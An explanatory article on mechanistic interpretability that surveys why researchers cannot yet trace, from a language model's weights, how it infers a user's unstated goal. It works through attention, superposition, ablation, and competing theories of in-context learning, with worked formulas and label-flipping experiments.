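# Why researchers cannot yet explain, from the weights, how a language model attends to a user's evident goal

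## What a weight-level explanation of a language model would have to show

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Training sets billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, which define what the model computes. Developers choose the training data and procedure but do not set the weights by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that examines the inside of a trained network to work out how it produces its behaviour. Chatbot models usually infer what a user wants, even when the user has not said it, and respond to that. The field has not yet explained how they do this.

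Suppose someone says they made a birthday present for their mother, then writes, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The message contains no request, but most people would understand that the sender hopes for some appreciation. If the sender had said the birdhouse was going into a portfolio, the same closing words would call for criticism. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested six open models on messages of this kind. Just before each model began its reply, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off the model's internal numbers) distinguished the two wishes with an accuracy between 0.87 and 0.95. A classifier that only counted the words in the messages reached 0.65. But even when senders said outright that they were proud of what they had made, three of the six models offered unrequested feedback roughly four times in ten.

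Researchers know that these models contain information about the user's goal but do not always use it. They do not know which weights let a model infer a wish for appreciation from the mention of a mother's birthday, or which weights determine whether the reply reflects that wish.

An evident goal is something the user wants that is clear from context, even if unstated. A plain instruction, a list of worked examples, or a mention of a birthday present can each make a goal evident.

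### From tokens to a reply

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original design) for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

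$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has added its output. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Since everything in the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each part of the model added to the score of a particular word.

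The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are its neurons. Only attention moves information between positions, using attention heads that run in parallel.

A head has four weight matrices. From the residual stream at each position, three of them compute a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key settles how much the first reads from the second, and the value is what it reads. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

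$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive shares that add up to one: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Say that $d$ is 64 and that the query at the third token of a text has dot products of 16, 0 and 0 with the keys of the first three tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ gives scores of 2, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39, so the first position gets 7.39/9.39 = 0.79 of the attention and the other two get about 0.11 each. The head then mixes the three values in those proportions, and its fourth matrix, the output matrix, writes the mixture back into the stream. Without the division by 8 the first position would have taken practically everything. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such lopsided shares slow down training, because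 softmax then hardly responds to small changes in the scores.

Practitioners call the 0.79 an "attention weight", which is confusing because the number is an activation that the model computes for each prompt, not one of the weights learned in training.

### Two meanings of "attend"

In the technical sense, a head attends to a token when it gives that token a large share of its attention. This does not establish that the model attends to a user's goal in the ordinary sense of registering it and acting on it. One reason is that the query and key matrices determine where a head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies, and the two are separable, as Elhage and colleagues stress. At the end of the birdhouse message, a head could give 0.79 of its attention to "mother" and copy only the fact that the text is in English.

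Softmax also makes each head's attention weights sum to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when the prompt holds nothing useful to it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied models of three to four billion parameters that label sentences after seeing a few labelled examples, and found heads that put their unused attention on the first token, called an attention sink. Heavy attention there means that the head is copying nothing in particular. Information can also travel in stages. In the same models, earlier heads write what kind of sentence came before into the label words, and the final position reads it from there. A map of the final position's attention would therefore show the labels but not the sentences. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that attention patterns can often mislead.

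### Four levels of explanation

Explanations of how a model handles the birdhouse message can stop at four different depths.

The shallowest level of explanation is behavioural, in which researchers change the message and observe the reply. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that unusual cases and patterns of failure narrow down which mechanisms could be at work. Such experiments cannot identify a single mechanism, though, because two networks can give the same answers by quite different computations.

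The explanation would also have to show what the model represents. A probe that separates "wants appreciation" from "wants criticism" shows that the information is present in the activations. Williams and colleagues distinguish the content of a representation (here, the sender's wish) from its vehicle, the internal pattern that carries it. A successful probe has found a candidate vehicle, but later parts of the model may not use it.

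Researchers intervene on a model to learn what it causally uses. They can remove a component's contribution (ablation), copy in an activation from another run, or add a chosen direction to the residual stream (steering). When Kwon steered one small model, the share of replies that respected the sender's wish rose from 0.65 to 0.98. This shows that the model's later layers respond to the added direction, but it doesn't explain how the unaided model arrives at such a direction or why it so often fails to act on it. Both questions also remain open for function vectors, which are task representations that researchers can transfer from one prompt to another.

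A weight-level explanation has to show which weights compute the internal state from the user's words and which turn that state into a reply. A circuit, meaning a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a behaviour, provides only part of this explanation. Naming a single head of the original transformer, for example, identifies four matrices of 512 by 64, or 131,072 numbers, but not which parts of them produce the behaviour. Circuits that run through transcoders, which are trained to imitate a layer in a more readable form, explain the model's weights even less directly because transcoders have their own weights. Some newer methods therefore split the model's weight matrices themselves into simple pieces, called parameter subcomponents. Williams and colleagues doubt that any such split is the one true decomposition of a network, and would judge each by how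 well it supports prediction and intervention.

### What the explanation must pass

A weight-level explanation should identify the weights precisely enough that another researcher could find them in the file and check that they perform the computation in question. A general location, such as "somewhere in the later layers", is too vague for this. The explanation may identify a group of weights or a direction within a matrix.

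A weight-level explanation should let researchers predict what the model does on prompts they didn't use to build the explanation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour from its mechanisms "even on arbitrary inputs". Researchers who built an explanation from prompts about birdhouses should be able to use it to predict how the model will handle a request for a retirement party poem, including the cases where the model will get it wrong.

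It should survive ablation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give formulas for two sides of this. Let $S$ be the parts that the explanation names and $M$ a measure of performance, which they average over many prompts:

$$\text{necessity} = 1-\frac{M(\text{model without } S)}{M(\text{intact model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(S \text{ alone})}{M(\text{intact model})}$$

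A common choice for $M$ is the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, measured in natural-log units called nats. Suppose the intact model has a margin of 2 nats, meaning it favours the right answer by about seven to one. If removing $S$ leaves a margin of 0.5, necessity is 0.75. If disabling everything except $S$ leaves 1.6, sufficiency is 0.8. These numbers mean little until researchers compare them with results for randomly chosen parts of the same size. It is also not enough to show that weights of a certain design could produce the behaviour. Gao and Gao set the weights of a small transformer by hand and reproduced the main steps of their circuit, but they note that this alone does not show that training would arrive at the same design.

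Finally, the explanation should say why the other weights do not matter, which is the hardest requirement to meet. High sufficiency shows only that the model could do without the remaining components on the prompts tested. The reason might be that those components write into directions that nothing downstream reads, or that they stay inactive unless the text is computer code. Barez and colleagues add a converse check, specificity, which tests whether tampering with $S$ leaves unrelated behaviours unchanged. Without this check, a component that the model needs for all of its English would be mistaken for one specific to the user's goal.

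### Why readable weights are not yet understood

Anyone who downloads an open model can print every weight in it. Elhage and colleagues compare the remaining task to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. Their analysis shows that one could rotate the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. A single weight therefore has no meaning in isolation, since the rotation would change almost every number in those matrices.

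The rotation does not change the neurons inside the MLPs, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. That made neurons a natural place to look for meaning. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers at first hoped to find one neuron per concept. Instead, they found that most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

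The leading explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) examined the idea in very small networks, one of which had to fit five features into two dimensions. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart. The cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so reading one feature also picks up nearly a third of an adjacent feature's signal when that feature is active. This interference does little harm if each feature is rare, because two features seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and that neurons with several meanings can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Whatever the cause, deleting such a neuron's weights to test one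 concept disturbs all the others it represents.

Conversely, one function can be spread across many components. In the models that Gao and Gao traced, about twenty heads carry information from each example sentence to its label, and about ninety read the labels at the end. None of these heads is necessary. Knocking out six of the twenty did no more harm than knocking out six random heads from the same layers. Kwon found the same thing with goals, where disabling late heads one at a time never changed more than one reply in sixteen. Longer replies also take more work to explain, because most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and a reply about a birdhouse has dozens.

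Another weakness of ablation is that other parts of the model seem to compensate for the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers knock out one attention layer, another increases its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler reading. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and gradually varied the signal from the one or two neurons that contribute most to the verdict. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those pushed against it. On this reading, the opposition already exists in the undamaged model, and deleting the source only removes it.

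Ablation can understate a component's importance. If a component adds 3 nats to the margin and a counterweight takes 1 away in response, deleting the component lowers the margin by only 2. Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict from the weights alone which directions would respond most strongly. They measured how closely the vector that the source neuron writes aligns with the weights that read it, and the rank correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Their evidence comes mainly from one narrow task, but it connects a behaviour under ablation to particular weights.

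The last obstacle is that the same weights have different effects in different contexts. When Gao and Gao replaced made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar" with ordinary words such as "animal" and "food", 73 more heads in the middle and upper layers of one model began to affect the answer. With the made-up labels, those heads had attended to the same places but had almost no effect. A list of important weights therefore holds only for a kind of prompt, and an explanation has to include the rule by which the prompt determines which of them affect the answer.

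## Theories of what examples in a prompt do

Someone who wants to know Marie Curie's nationality can ask a language model directly, or can write "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability after those lines, although nothing in the prompt states the task. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. Each worked example, an input with its answer, is called a demonstration.

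Theorists disagree about what the examples in a prompt do. The examples might help the model recognise a task from its training, in which case the weights already contain the task. Or the model might work out a rule from the examples as it runs, in which case the weights contain a general procedure for learning rules. Other researchers treat the examples as equivalent to a temporary change in the weights.

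### Recognising a task from training

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, began from the fact that documents hang together. A short biography tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that predicts text well has to infer early on what kind of document it is reading. They call the hidden kind a concept. On their account demonstrations trigger the same inference, and the model's prediction is an average over concepts, each counted according to how probable the prompt makes it:

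$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

Suppose that a task has a prior probability of 0.01 and that each demonstration is three times as likely under this task as under the alternatives. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each demonstration multiplies them by three. After four demonstrations they are 81 to 99, a probability of 0.45. After five they are 243 to 99, or 0.71, and after eight the probability is above 0.98. Accuracy can therefore jump within a few demonstrations even though each one supplies the same amount of evidence, adding 1.10 to the natural logarithm of the odds.

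Xie and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the prompt, $\theta$ a rival, $S_n$ the $n$ demonstrations and $x$ the new input. The evidence for the rival relative to the right concept is $\exp(n\cdot r_n(\theta))$, where

$$r_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}$$

In the example above $r_n$ is −1.10. Whenever it settles at a negative number, the rival's share shrinks exponentially and only $\theta^*$ is left.

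A list of demonstrations does not look like training text. Biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump makes the concept harder to infer. Xie and colleagues show that, given enough demonstrations, the model still reaches the best possible answer if the information in each demonstration outweighs the error introduced by the jumps. Both the inputs and the answers count as evidence, and longer demonstrations help because they contain more information per jump.

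Their proof assumes a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly. To see whether real networks come close, they trained small ones on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, and also when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training. The second failure is expected if in-context learning only recognizes concepts the model learned in training.

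The theory did not explain some of their results. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent, whereas order cannot matter in the worked example, because multiplying by three gives the same product in any sequence. A 16-layer transformer also scored 85 percent against a 12-layer one's 81, though both predicted held-out training text equally well. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models used in practice, and Bayesian curves can fit real behaviour well. But Bayes' rule describes only how outputs relate to prompts, not how the weights produce that relation.

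### Learning a rule while the model runs

The rival theory grew out of an artificial task. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained a transformer on prompts that list inputs $x_i$ with answers $y_i = w^\top x_i$, where $w$ is a random vector, and the transformer had to give the answer for a new input. Each prompt has a new $w$, so the network cannot store the rules and must work each one out from the examples. Least squares, the textbook way of fitting a line to data, is the best possible method for this task, so the network's answers can be compared with it.

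Developers train neural networks by gradient descent: they calculate how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then move all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can reproduce such a step on a small linear model that exists only implicitly, in the activations. They left out softmax, so that each position reads from the others in proportion to the raw match between query and key. Take a linear model $\hat y = Wx$ that starts at $W=0$. One step of size $\eta$ on the squared error over $N$ demonstrations, applied to a new input $x_q$, gives

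$$\Delta W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i x_i^\top,\qquad \hat y=\Delta W x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

The expression on the right is also attention without softmax, with $x_q$ as the query, the $x_i$ as keys and the $y_i$ as values. For example, if the demonstrations are $(1,0)$ with answer 2 and $(0,1)$ with answer 3, and $\eta/N=1$, a gradient step sets $W$ to $(2,3)$, which predicts 5 for the input $(1,1)$. Attention gives the same prediction by multiplying each answer by the dot product of its input and the new one, then adding the results, $2\times1+3\times1=5$.

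The matrices that do this are simple to write down. The query and key matrices keep the input and discard the answer, and the value matrix computes the current error on each demonstration. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a layer from scratch on ten-dimensional tasks and compared it with their hand-written one. After they corrected for an arbitrary scaling factor, the two sets of matrices visibly matched. A layer with weights halfway between the two performed just as well, and the trained and hand-written layers failed in the same way on inputs larger than any in training. This is a full explanation of the layer from its weights, and it predicts where the layer will fail.

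The gradient descent explanation fits only a very small network. A single layer with softmax did not match gradient descent. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent and behaved more like an improved variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. For five separate layers, the simple comparison of weights no longer worked. The design also requires each input and its answer to share one token. When they were in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to copy each answer next to its input and then take one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their finding to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

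Gradient descent is not the only method that fits. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer can carry out either gradient descent or ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients:

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the demonstrated inputs and $Y$ lists their answers. The researchers then trained ordinary transformers, with softmax, on eight-dimensional problems and asked which textbook method gave the most similar predictions. A single gradient step was closest for one-layer networks, though the fit was poor. Networks of two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. A probe could recover $X^\top Y$ in a trained network by about layer 7 and the solution $\hat w$ by about layer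 12, the order used to calculate them by hand. The probe had to be nonlinear, while the proofs store these quantities in linear form, so the trained network does not simply follow the proofs.

It is doubtful that any of this carries over to models trained on text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that showing some weights can imitate gradient descent does not show that ordinary training on text produces them. The synthetic networks were trained only on lists of inputs and answers. The hand-written design also has the number of demonstrations built into one matrix, but the number given to a language model varies. They also object that the design would leave over 99.99 percent of the entries in LLaMA-7B's query and key matrices at zero, when far fewer are even close to zero. This objection is weaker, because rotating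 the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

Shen and colleagues' best evidence against the theory that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent is that the order of the demonstrations matters. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the demonstrations, so shuffling them makes no difference, but LLaMA-7B's output probabilities shifted when it was given eight labelled news items in ten different orders. This does not rule out every version of the theory, because gradient descent that takes one demonstration at a time also depends on order. Shen and colleagues also found that in-context learning and fine-tuning on the same demonstrations changed the model's output differently, and concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

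### Context as a temporary change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the first matrix in the MLP, $W$. Let $a$ be the MLP's input at the last token when the prompt contains only the query, and $a_C$ its input when the demonstrations are there as well. They look for a change $\Delta W$ that would let the MLP behave, without the demonstrations, as if they were present:

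$$(W+\Delta W)\,a=W a_C\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta W\,a=W(a_C-a)$$

Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the matrix by $a$ confirms the result, because $a^\top a=\lVert a\rVert^2$ cancels the denominator. The matrix is a column times a row, called a rank-one matrix, and it has no effect on inputs at right angles to $a$.

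For a two-dimensional check, take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad a_C=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The context has added $(2,0)$, which $W$ maps to $(2,0)$, and $\lVert a\rVert^2=2$. So

$$\Delta W=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta W)a=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

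and $Wa_C$ is $(5,1)$ as well. In a real transformer the residual stream also runs past the MLP, so the exact version needs an added vector besides the matrix. Dherin and colleagues checked that version on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two ways of computing the output agreed to about one part in a million.

If the demonstrations stay the same but the query changes so that $a$ is $(1,-1)$, and the context again adds $(2,0)$, the old $\Delta W$ maps this $a$ to zero and has no effect. The correct weight change is now $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$. The same demonstrations require a different weight change for each query, and calculating it requires $a_C$, which comes from running the model with the demonstrations in place. The identity restates the effect of the context after the fact without explaining how the attention layers computed $a_C$, which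 is where the model must have identified the task.

Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the model never computes $\Delta W$ and that the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including a network's random weights before training. They also show that adding the context token by token gives a series of updates with the form of gradient descent, though they note that any series of additive updates can take that form. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity, finds that the update is still rank one, and leaves models trained on language to future work.

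An identity becomes informative when researchers ask something that it does not guarantee, such as whether one fixed patch would do for many queries. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single patch to as many as 100 queries in a one-layer network, and it approximated the effect of the context on new queries too. That network did only linear regression; an implicit rank-one edit tried elsewhere gave poor results. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, took the same approach to attention heads in language models. If $u'$ is what a head would output with the demonstrations hidden, its actual output is exactly

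$$u=w\,u'+b$$

where $w$ is the share of attention left for the rest of the prompt and $b$ is what the head reads from the demonstrations. Both depend on the query. Xiong and colleagues found them stable enough across queries of one task to average, and replaying the averages without demonstrations recovered much of the benefit. That stability is a fact about the trained models, and a theory of in-context learning has to account for it.

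### Circuits that small transformers learn

Neither Bayes' rule nor the weight-change identity specifies which parts of a network respond to the examples. The best-known part proposed for this role is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. It attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability that the same token will come next. If a text has mentioned Marta Kowalski once, an induction head makes "Kowalski" more likely after the next "Marta". Two heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Kowalski" records "Marta". The later head looks for a position where the recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token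 at that position.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads appeared during a brief period early in training, when the networks also gained most of their ability to use context. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads appeared also shifted when this ability improved, and removing the heads from small networks greatly reduced it. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small networks without MLPs, but for large models their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is mainly correlational. They also measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which includes every benefit of context, even plain repetition, and not just learning a task from demonstrations.

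Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found both recognition and rule-learning in one kind of network. They drew $K$ Markov chains, which are random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. They generated all the training sequences from these chains and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state. To trace circuits, they replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the prediction changed. They found four circuits, which emerged at different values of $K$ and stages of training.

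| Circuit | What it measures in the sequence | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | Uses those frequencies directly |
| 2-Gen | Which states follow which | Uses what has followed the current state so far |
| 1-Mem | How often each state occurs | Identifies a training chain and recalls its transition table |
| 2-Mem | Which states follow which | Identifies a training chain and recalls its transition table |

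The 2-Gen circuit is a statistical induction head, which works like an ordinary induction head except that it averages over all earlier occurrences of the current state. If state 3 has come up eight times, followed six times by state 7 and twice by state 1, the head assigns a probability of about 0.75 to state 7 and 0.25 to state 1. It needs no stored knowledge of the chain, so it works on chains that the network wasn't trained on.

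Gibson and colleagues call the 2-Mem circuit a task recognition head. The first layer turns each neighbouring pair of states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the last MLP, $\psi$, combines the average with the current state $s_n$ to give the prediction $\hat\pi_n$:

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

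The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector, an internal state that encodes the task. When the researchers took it from a sequence of chain B and inserted it while the network was reading chain A, the network made its predictions from B's transition table. Simple decoders trained on $\varphi_n$ indicated that it represents how probable each stored chain is, rather than the transition statistics. This probability corresponds to $p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})$ in the account of Xie and colleagues, and here it is in a specific vector that specific layers write and read.

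Which circuit a network ends up using depends on the variety of its training data. Every network began with 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then memorised them. With more, the statistical induction head formed before memorisation began. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between the induction head and memorisation. They tested this by slowing the learning of the induction head, which roughly doubled the threshold. Between 94 and about 7,000 chains, further training replaced the induction head with recognition of the chain, because a network that can identify the chain needs less of the sequence to predict well. Above 7,000, the network apparently cannot store the chains and continues to generalise. They did not observe this upper limit directly but inferred it from how training times lengthened as $K$ grew. A separate extrapolation gave about 5,000.

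A language model's training text contains some tasks millions of times and others hardly ever, so circuits that work by lookup and circuits that retrieve latent tasks could plausibly exist in the same model. There is better evidence for lookup, which is how Gao and Gao's circuit for labelling sentences works, as an induction head does. Gibson and colleagues note that researchers have proposed that large language models also retrieve latent tasks, but that nobody has yet found a circuit in them that does this.

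### Telling the theories apart

Different theories can predict the same answer for a prompt. Suppose a rule has the form $y=wx$, with $w$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the answers contain noise of variance 1. The prompt has one demonstration, $x=1$ with $y=4$. Bayesian inference estimates $w$ as 2, halfway between the prior mean and the data. Ridge regression with $\lambda=1$ gives $4/(1+1)=2$. One gradient step of size 0.5 from zero also gives 2. The Bayesian and ridge estimates agree because their formulas are the same when $\lambda$ equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Akyürek and colleagues found that their trained networks followed this formula as they varied the noise. A second, identical demonstration moves the Bayesian and ridge estimates to 2.67, while a single step on the averaged error stays at 2. The weight-change identity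 fits all of these outcomes, so they cannot be used to test it.

The number of demonstrations a model needs is better evidence of whether it is recognising a task or fitting a rule. If it is recognising a task, it should need more demonstrations for tasks that were rarer in training. When each demonstration is three times as likely under the right task as under the alternatives, a task ten times rarer needs about two more demonstrations to reach the same probability. A model that fits a rule by least squares needs as many noise-free demonstrations as the rule has unknowns, however familiar the rule is.

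Testing a model on a task absent from its training should distinguish recognition, which should fail, from rule-learning, which should not. But it is hard to establish that a task was absent from a language model's training text, and success on a new task would not identify the circuit. Gibson and colleagues built a stripped-down network that had a task recognition head but could not form an induction head. Given enough different chains and a task vector of about 100 numbers, one for each entry in the transition table, it predicted unseen chains about as well as an induction head does.

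A more practical test is to put wrong answers in the demonstrations. In the gradient-descent formula, the prediction is a weighted sum of the demonstrated answers, so random answers should ruin it. In the Bayesian account, the inputs and their layout are also evidence of the task, so a model could still recognise it and answer correctly.

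## Experiments that change the examples and watch the answers

To test whether a language model recognises a task or learns a rule, researchers can change the answers in the demonstrations and record how the model answers a new input. This does not require looking inside the model. Most of these experiments use classification, where the answer is one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. With two labels, the predictions are as follows.

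| Labels in the demonstrations | A model that only recognises the task | A model that learns the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Still answers correctly | Drops to guessing |
| Flipped ("positive" and "negative" trade places) | Still answers correctly | Gives the opposite of the correct answer |
| Invented ("foo" and "bar") | Has to guess | Answers correctly in the new labels |

### Random labels

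In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six models, the largest of them GPT-3, 16 demonstrations from each of up to 26 datasets. They replaced every label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. On a two-label task, about half of the random labels are right by chance, so the pairs as a whole carry no information about which label goes with which input. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

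Other changes lowered scores more. In most set-ups tested, replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

Their result has limits. Several of the models were hardly better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so their scores had little room to fall. GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points when every label was wrong. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, repeated the test on newer base models, which have not been trained to follow users. On a task with four labels (dog, cat, bird and fish), accuracy was 78 to 92 percent with correct labels and 45 to 73 percent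 with random ones.

Liu also found that identical labels reduce accuracy far more than random ones do. When all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 12 percent or less in all six models tested. Adding one "dog" demonstration just before the question raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, but the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog".

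The nonsense-word result supports the finding of Min and colleagues that models take the set of possible answers from the demonstrations. Liu considers the result inconsistent with Bayesian inference over tasks, because the nonsense words match no concept from training. That conclusion is too strong, since a Bayesian learner could infer that the prompt calls for one of the demonstrated words, whatever they mean.

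### Flipped and invented labels

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, follow a consistent rule, but it contradicts the model's training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested five model families with 16 demonstrations per label. They scored the answers against the original labels, so accuracy well below 50 percent means the model has adopted the flipped rule. When they flipped every label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent. Reversing all its original answers would have given 9.7 percent. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to guessing level, and smaller models mostly kept to the original answers.

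They concluded that models gain the ability to override their training as they get larger. Their best evidence comes from Google's PaLM family, three models that differ only in size, because OpenAI had not published the sizes of its newer models. They also compared PaLM with versions that Google had trained further to follow instructions. The accuracy of these instruct models never fell clearly below guessing, even with every label flipped, while that of the ordinary PaLM models fell as low as 31 percent. With invented labels, though, the smallest instruct model beat its ordinary counterpart by 9.6 points. Instruction training made the models better at learning new labels, but also more likely to keep using familiar labels in their usual sense.

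Model size has since become a poor guide to how a model responds to flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, flipped labels for eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.5 percent with one flipped demonstration, 83.4 with two, 66.4 with four and 37.4 with eight. The last score is worse than guessing, which the far larger GPT-3 had not been on average. Llama's instruct version fell to 47.4 percent, while Gemma-3-4B stayed at 81.6.

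Krishna Kumar nonetheless concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero in every condition. This rate counts answers that match both the correct label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are the relevant evidence, and they show that several models had moved partway to the flipped rule after eight demonstrations.

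*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon, both older models, usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even with as many demonstrations as the prompt could hold. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that demonstrations alone still work badly for flipped labels, and that further training, which changes the weights, works much better. A model can still learn something from flipped labels while doing worse with them than with normal ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) counted the flipped answer as correct and found that all its models could learn flipped tasks to some degree, including one with 1.2 billion parameters.

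### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used random and invented labels to measure the two abilities separately. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of many sizes on 16 datasets. With random labels, a model can rely only on its ability to recognise the task. The invented labels were numbers, letters or symbols, and the researchers removed all instructions from those prompts. They also reassigned the labels for each prompt because models associated "0" with negative reviews.

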